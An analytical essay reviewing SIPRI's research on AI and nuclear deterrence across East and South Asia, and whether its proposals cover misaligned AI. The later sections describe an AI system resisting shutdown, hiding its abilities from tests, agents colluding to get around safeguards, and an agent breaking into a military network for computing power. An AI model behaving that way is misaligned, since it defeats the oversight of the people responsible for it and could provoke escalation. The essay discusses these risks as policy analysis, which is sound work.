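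These fears put pressure on the pledge of no first use, which China and India have both made. A state that keeps this pledge has to rely on forces that can survive a nuclear first strike. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues described both pledges as already under stress. Several workshop experts blamed the American pursuit of "absolute security", including more precise weapons and better missile defences.

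One expert at the East Asia workshop thought that American advances had not yet greatly affected China's pledge. But if such advances turned a country's second strike into a "third strike", too late to serve as retaliation, that country would have to respond. China's nuclear build-up may alarm its neighbours, but it could also make the pledge easier to keep, because more Chinese weapons would survive an attack.

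SIPRI's experts saw North Korea as the state most tempted to adopt AI before it was safe. Its leaders fear an attack aimed at removing them and cannot match their enemies' conventional forces. Boulanin and colleagues could imagine North Korea automating its nuclear launch, or making provocative statements about doing so, to discourage such an attack. They did not think its AI would change the nuclear balance, and worried more that an uncrewed vehicle might malfunction or be hacked.

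Outsiders know little about North Korea's AI, and the Beijing workshop brought together experts from seven countries but none from North Korea. Still, the forecast about provocative statements was a good one. In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not show that a machine would carry out the order, because officers with instructions prepared in advance could do the same.

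### South Asia

India raised the subject long before SIPRI's project. In 1988, ten years before India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, an Indian minister warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that nuclear command systems might become increasingly automated.

Topychkanov explains in his introduction that Indian writers often object to treating South Asia as a separate nuclear region. Pakistan's nuclear doctrine is about India, but India also has to deter China. SIPRI's hypothesis about imbalance is hard to apply here because an Indian weapon that narrows the gap with China can widen the gap with Pakistan.

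Kritika Roy, an analyst at a defence institute in New Delhi, argues that the effect of autonomy depends largely on what a system is for. She thinks it could be beneficial in missile defence, where a response has to be immediate. But fully autonomous offensive weapons could convince an opponent that its best defence is to strike first. Pakistan might not accept this distinction, since an India protected from retaliation would have less to lose by attacking.

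Roy also warns that autonomous systems can behave unexpectedly when they interact. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to each other and produced a crash that cost the American stock market an estimated $1 trillion. She asks what similar behaviour would do on a battlefield.

In 2020, Roy thought this danger was still distant for India. Indian procurement avoids risk, and she expected using machine learning in critical military systems to take many years and probably another revolution in AI. India has moved faster than she expected, as its AI-guided BrahMos missiles show.

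In the same volume, Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, argues that AI, drone swarms and new high-energy explosives could together cause damage similar to a nuclear strike, without the radiation. This would be awkward for a country committed to no first use, because its pledge would rule out a nuclear response to such an attack.

Saima Aman Sial, a researcher in Islamabad, presents a Pakistani view and finds cause for concern overall. She thinks AI could help stability by improving early warning and making deterrence more credible, but could also increase nuclear risk, especially if states combine AI-enabled weapons with plans for pre-emptive attack. Boulanin and colleagues also cite her view that insecure states may accept the risks of autonomous nuclear delivery.

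Pakistan had a motive to automate but had made even less visible progress than India. Topychkanov's volume attributes the slow pace in both countries partly to scarce resources and inefficient defence industries. This adds a condition missing from Horowitz's theory, which is that an insecure state also needs the money and expertise to automate. As AI becomes cheaper, this obstacle will probably shrink.

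The volume's contributors did not expect AI to cause a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, or between India and China, in the foreseeable future. They pointed out that India and Pakistan had few military applications of AI. The loss of a drone also seems unlikely to lead India and Pakistan to use nuclear weapons, because they got through a crisis in February 2019 without doing so. On 26 February, the second day of SIPRI's Colombo workshop, Indian aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan. The next day, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, whom it soon returned.

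If a conflict approached the nuclear threshold, Pakistan would have more reason than India to cross it first. Its conventional forces are weaker, and it has not pledged to avoid using nuclear weapons first.

The contributors' forecast also held through the fighting of May 2025, but the argument that the region has little military AI is now weaker. Storing warheads separately from their delivery systems has been another source of reassurance, but Boulanin and colleagues note that China, India and Pakistan are reportedly moving away from this practice as they put nuclear weapons on submarines.

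### Human control and no first use

Experts from all three regions opposed fully automated nuclear launch. Workshop participants thought that nuclear-armed states generally agreed it would be morally wrong to give up human control of the decision. But Su and colleagues found in 2025 that governments had still not clearly defined terms such as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A person in the loop usually has to approve an action before a machine can take it, while a person on the loop can only stop a machine that will otherwise go ahead.

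Topychkanov says that Perimetr keeps a human in the loop but can also operate fully automatically. In his account, commanders can cancel a launch, but it proceeds if they stay silent. The definition matters because a government could operate such a system and still claim to support human control. Sethi warns in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, that AI is increasingly entering nuclear command systems despite the broad consensus on keeping humans in the loop.

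The experts disagreed more about no first use. Sauer recommends it to reduce the risks of AI, because it would give leaders more time to check a warning. Participants in the East and South Asian workshops discussed whether AI might lead China or India to abandon it. Both views can be right, since the pledge makes a crisis safer but is hard to keep for a state that doubts its forces would survive an attack. The United States and Russia have the largest arsenals and could make the pledge with the least risk, but neither has done so.

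## Do SIPRI's proposals cover AI that is misaligned or beyond control?

People can lose control of an AI system in three ways. For example, a government might use an AI program to tell whether it is under nuclear attack. The program may work well but leave the officers on duty with too little time or understanding of the situation to make a real decision. It may make a mistake that nobody predicted, perhaps because an enemy fed it false data. Or it may be misaligned, meaning that it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. If its developers penalized it heavily in training for missing an attack, it could learn to exaggerate ambiguous signals because that scored well, even if it could tell that most of them were harmless.

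A mistake and a misaligned goal can look the same from outside, since both may produce a false alarm. But making a program more capable usually reduces its mistakes, while making a misaligned program better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Boulanin and colleagues discuss people under time pressure and faulty software at length, but their list of risks does not include a system that works well in pursuit of the wrong goal. They list the general risks of AI as unpredictability, unreliability and vulnerability to attack. For military AI they add faster warfare, misread intentions, the spread of the technology to armed groups and the erosion of human control. They connect this loss of control with the speed of war, which leaves people no time to decide, rather than with a machine that resists its operators.

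### General AI in 2020 and now

The omission fits the way Boulanin and colleagues defined AI. They limited their report to narrow AI, which works reliably only on the task it was designed for, and set aside artificial general intelligence, which would at least match a human's ability to make sense of the world. Even the most optimistic researchers, they wrote, expected general intelligence to remain "in the realm of science fiction for the foreseeable future". They cite a 2017 article on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, would arrive by 2045, which is an odd source for that statement because Kurzweil was predicting a date.

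The forecast now looks wrong. In late 2026, a single language model can write software, prove mathematical theorems and work on a task for hours without supervision. People still disagree about whether to call this general intelligence, but it clearly isn't narrow AI as the term was used in 2020. The models in Payne's simulated crises were general-purpose products, not built for nuclear strategy.

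Narrow software can also be misaligned, as in the example of the warning program that exaggerates. The omission of general AI therefore explains only part of the gap in SIPRI's proposals. A general model can pursue a goal in more ways, including some its developers never considered.

SIPRI's researchers have since widened their definition. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) describes advanced models as having general capabilities that armed forces can adapt fairly easily to many tasks. In 2024, for example, the Chinese military built a tool for intelligence analysis and decision support from a language model that the American company Meta had made public. Su and colleagues see this mainly as a difficulty for regulators, because a rule that suits one use may not suit another. It also matters for misalignment,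 because a model that an army adapts from somebody else may already have goals from training that the army never saw.

### What the 2020 remedies would stop

Boulanin and colleagues recommend keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the only link between them. A faulty or misaligned warning program then cannot launch a weapon by itself, but it could still mislead those people.

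Several proposals are meant to help those people. Designers would test their screens and controls on users, measuring how well operators understand the situation and monitoring their physical reactions. Operators would train for the known problems of supervising machines, including automation bias, and commanders would spread decisions along the chain of command. No-first-use policies and lower alert levels would give leaders more time, which helps against a misaligned adviser as well as a mistaken one, provided that leaders have another source to check. China, India and Pakistan reportedly stored warheads apart from missiles in 2020, so a launch would have taken them at least a few days. But Boulanin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect Russia and the United States to lower their alert levels in the political climate of 2020.

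To provide other sources, they want warning systems to combine different types of sensor with algorithms trained on different data. Suppose, for illustration, that two detectors each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million cases (1,000 × 1,000). But if a tenth of their errors have a shared cause, such as the same unrealistic simulation in their training, they will be wrong together about once in 10,000 cases, or 100 times as often.

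The calculation assumes that errors happen by chance. An enemy who knows both detectors will look for a signal that fools them together. Two misaligned programs may also fail together if their developers rewarded them for the same thing, even when their data differ. Cross-checking also makes it more likely that a real attack is missed. If each detector misses one real attack in 100 (another invented number) and the government waits for both to agree, it will miss about two in 100. A state that fears missing an attack may therefore refuse to cross-check.

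Most of the other remedies depend on testing. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues knew of no reliable way to test whether machine-learning systems were safe. They therefore advised states to keep such systems out of the most critical parts of nuclear forces, above all command and control, until one existed. They proposed this because the systems are opaque and can make errors, but it is also their strongest protection against misaligned AI, and it works even if nobody knows how the software would fail.

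It is hard to decide when the tests are good enough. A test of accuracy shows how a program behaves under test conditions, and a misaligned program may behave differently elsewhere. In Payne's experiment, one model turned to nuclear attack only under a deadline, so a test without a deadline could have missed this behavior. The result is not clear evidence of misalignment, because the game rewarded winning. A model might also do worse work on some kinds of task without disclosing it, and a test would then understate its abilities.

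Boulanin and colleagues also propose that nuclear-armed states cooperate on AI safety, meaning joint research into methods that could certify a system as safe to use. This is narrower than studying misaligned goals, but the same arrangement could cover both. Rivals have a common interest in each other's warning systems working properly, and academics can discuss much of the research without touching on military secrets. Boulanin and colleagues propose that academics meet first, then academics with officials, and finally governments alone. Among United Nations bodies, they prefer the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which can set up groups of technical experts. The obvious alternative, the Conference on Disarmament, had achieved nothing substantial in two decades.

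SIPRI's most ambitious proposal is an international ban on fully automated nuclear command and control. Most workshop participants thought a general treaty on military AI was premature, but all of them were uncomfortable with full automation. A ban would rule out a launch without a human decision, whether the cause was a fault or a misaligned goal, but it would not affect the advice the human receives.

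Verifying the ban would also be difficult. Inspectors would have to read the code of a nuclear command system, and no state is likely to let them. Boulanin and colleagues therefore suggest that the ban might have to do without verification, like the 1972 convention on biological weapons. Even access to the code would be of limited use, because a machine-learning program's goals are not written in it. Inspectors might confirm that a launch requires a human order but still learn little about the software advising the person who gives it.

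### Beyond "human in the loop"

Governments have mostly responded by promising human control. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made this promise in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

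Su and colleagues report that the United States included this wording in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before the international launch in November because talks with allies had shown that more discussion was needed. The wording returned in 2024 in the blueprint of an international summit on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries, including Pakistan, endorsed the blueprint. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint. In November 2024, however, President Xi Jinping joined President Joe Biden in stressing human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

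The promise is vague. "Informing" a decision could include every program that filters satellite data, or only the final briefing. States also authorize nuclear use in different ways, so the same words would require different things from each of them. In their October 2025 report, Su and colleagues find that no government has fully explained which actions must stay in human hands. American policy requires a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional autonomous weapons. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that replacing a human in the nuclear decision is "currently impractical", which leaves open whether Russia might do so later.

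Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons object to the promise itself because they fear that a rule requiring human control will make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a human orders it.

Keeping a "human in the loop" offers limited protection against misaligned AI because the human can only judge what the software presents. Su and colleagues note that the phrase refers narrowly to the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it mainly addresses inadvertent use. In March 2025 they proposed two tiers of rules instead. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control, then tell each other where advanced AI worries them most and agree on red lines for particular command or delivery systems. Such limits should outlast limits on a model's technical features, which could soon be out of date.

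A red line that keeps advanced models out of a command system protects against misalignment better than any requirement for a person to approve the models' output, because it works regardless of the models' goals. But compliance would be hard to verify, since AI does not necessarily change how a weapon looks or behaves to an outside observer. Su and colleagues consider the access needed for verification practically impossible to obtain, even among cooperating states.

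SIPRI's proposals rely on measures that build trust, such as hotlines, common testing standards and sharing the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming could reveal a misaligned goal if the testers looked for one. States may be reluctant to share the results, though, because an adversary could use a list of weaknesses in a warning system to attack it.

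In October, Su and colleagues came closer to addressing AI that people cannot control. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, major technology companies had made a commitment that some described as a kill switch, to be used if a model's risks became intolerable. Su and colleagues suggest that a shutdown mechanism could also prevent unintended escalation in the nuclear domain.

Such a switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. AI safety researchers also worry that a capable system would resist being switched off, because it could not reach its goal once it was off. Shutting down a nuclear warning system in a crisis leaves a government without warning of an attack when it most needs it, and an enemy who gained access to the switch could shut the system down too. A shutdown mechanism therefore needs a backup that does not depend on the same software.

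Other proposals in the October report restrict what machines can do:

- **A ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems.** It might have to cover any platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states could not evade it by calling a system conventional. Su and colleagues think no such system is in operation yet, which should make a ban easier to accept.
- **Rules for dangerous encounters.** These could follow the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea, and would cover AI-enabled and autonomous vehicles, especially under water.
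- **Safety reviews of nuclear forces.** The United States began one in 2022. Su and colleagues want such reviews to consider technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.
- **Cooperation on safeguards.** Their precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code.

The code lock is a useful model for safeguards against misaligned AI because it does not rely on the good intentions of whoever is trying to use the weapon. It would therefore stop a program just as it would stop a rogue officer, unless the program could obtain the code or persuade someone to enter it.

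Su and colleagues also worry that language models used as advisers could contribute to escalation, and cite the study by Rivera and colleagues. Neither that study nor Payne's experiment establishes whether the escalation was caused by poor judgement, the design of the game or a goal that the developers did not intend. Each cause would need a different remedy.

### SIPRI's work on agents and civilian AI

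Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the political scientist S. M. Amadae wrote the essay *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons, computers and people* for Boulanin's Euro-Atlantic volume. In their concluding report, Boulanin and colleagues cite the essay when discussing how people could use fake videos to mislead nuclear decision makers, although it might be expected to cover misalignment as well.

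*Before it's too late*, a 2025 SIPRI essay on AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps), goes further. It begins with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that future models will amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is very different from the narrow AI of 2020. The essay calls for a prompt response to the risks of agents interacting with each other. SIPRI's announcement of a webinar on the same subject, *Governing the Peace and Security Risks of AI Agent Interactions*, warned that agents interacting at scale may behave in ways that are hard to predict and control.

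According to the website AI World, SIPRI's researchers contrast the usual worry about a single system going rogue with the danger of many agents interacting. They fear that these agents could start a cyberconflict by accident, disable infrastructure, or cooperate to get around safeguards. Each agent might be doing what its own user wanted, much like the trading programs in the 2010 stock market crash. The result would be beyond anyone's control even if no single agent were misaligned, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal the danger.

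SIPRI has also begun to look beyond military AI. In November 2025 it published *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink. In the summary, SIPRI acknowledges that the debate had centred "almost exclusively on military applications". It proposes responsible innovation as the remedy, which gives more of the work to AI developers.

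SIPRI's 2026 yearbook covers the governance of military and civilian AI in separate sections of one chapter, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The division is convenient for describing negotiations, but a general model can have both civilian and military uses, as Meta's did when the Chinese military adapted it.

### Danger from outside the command system

Arms-control researchers have good reasons to concentrate on states and their command systems. Governments own the weapons and can make rules about them. Cold War false alarms also provide evidence about faulty equipment and hurried decisions, while evidence about misaligned AI comes mainly from experiments. Boulanin and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that states are unlikely to solve the problems inherent in AI without universities and companies, which produce much of the technology.

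AI safety researchers reply that a general model could cause harm without entering a command system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes the broader point in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." He was speaking of agents in general, which can work for hours or days with access to the internet and their users' accounts.

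SIPRI's scenarios of interference by third parties suggest how misaligned AI could add to nuclear risk. Boulanin and colleagues describe an outsider who uses fake videos to raise tension between nuclear powers, and Su and colleagues mention cyber operations by third parties who want to provoke a conflict. Both scenarios assume a human culprit, and Boulanin and colleagues doubt that many people would have both the means and the motive. A misaligned AI agent could provoke a conflict without aiming to. For instance, it could break into a military network in search of computing power, and the network's owner could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack.

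Many of SIPRI's remedies would still help in that case. A government could use a hotline to tell another that it was not responsible, though this would help only if the other government believed it. Independent sensors could show that no missiles were in the air, and lower alert levels would leave time to investigate. A ban on automated launch would do little, because people would be deciding to launch because of a false belief.

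Preventing the intrusion would require controls on the model itself. Su and colleagues describe some early steps. In October 2024, the White House called for systematic tests of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear dangers. Anthropic has worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons on software that detects potentially harmful conversations about nuclear technology. The tests measure what a model can do, and the software detects users who ask the model for dangerous help, so both could miss an agent acting on a goal of its own.
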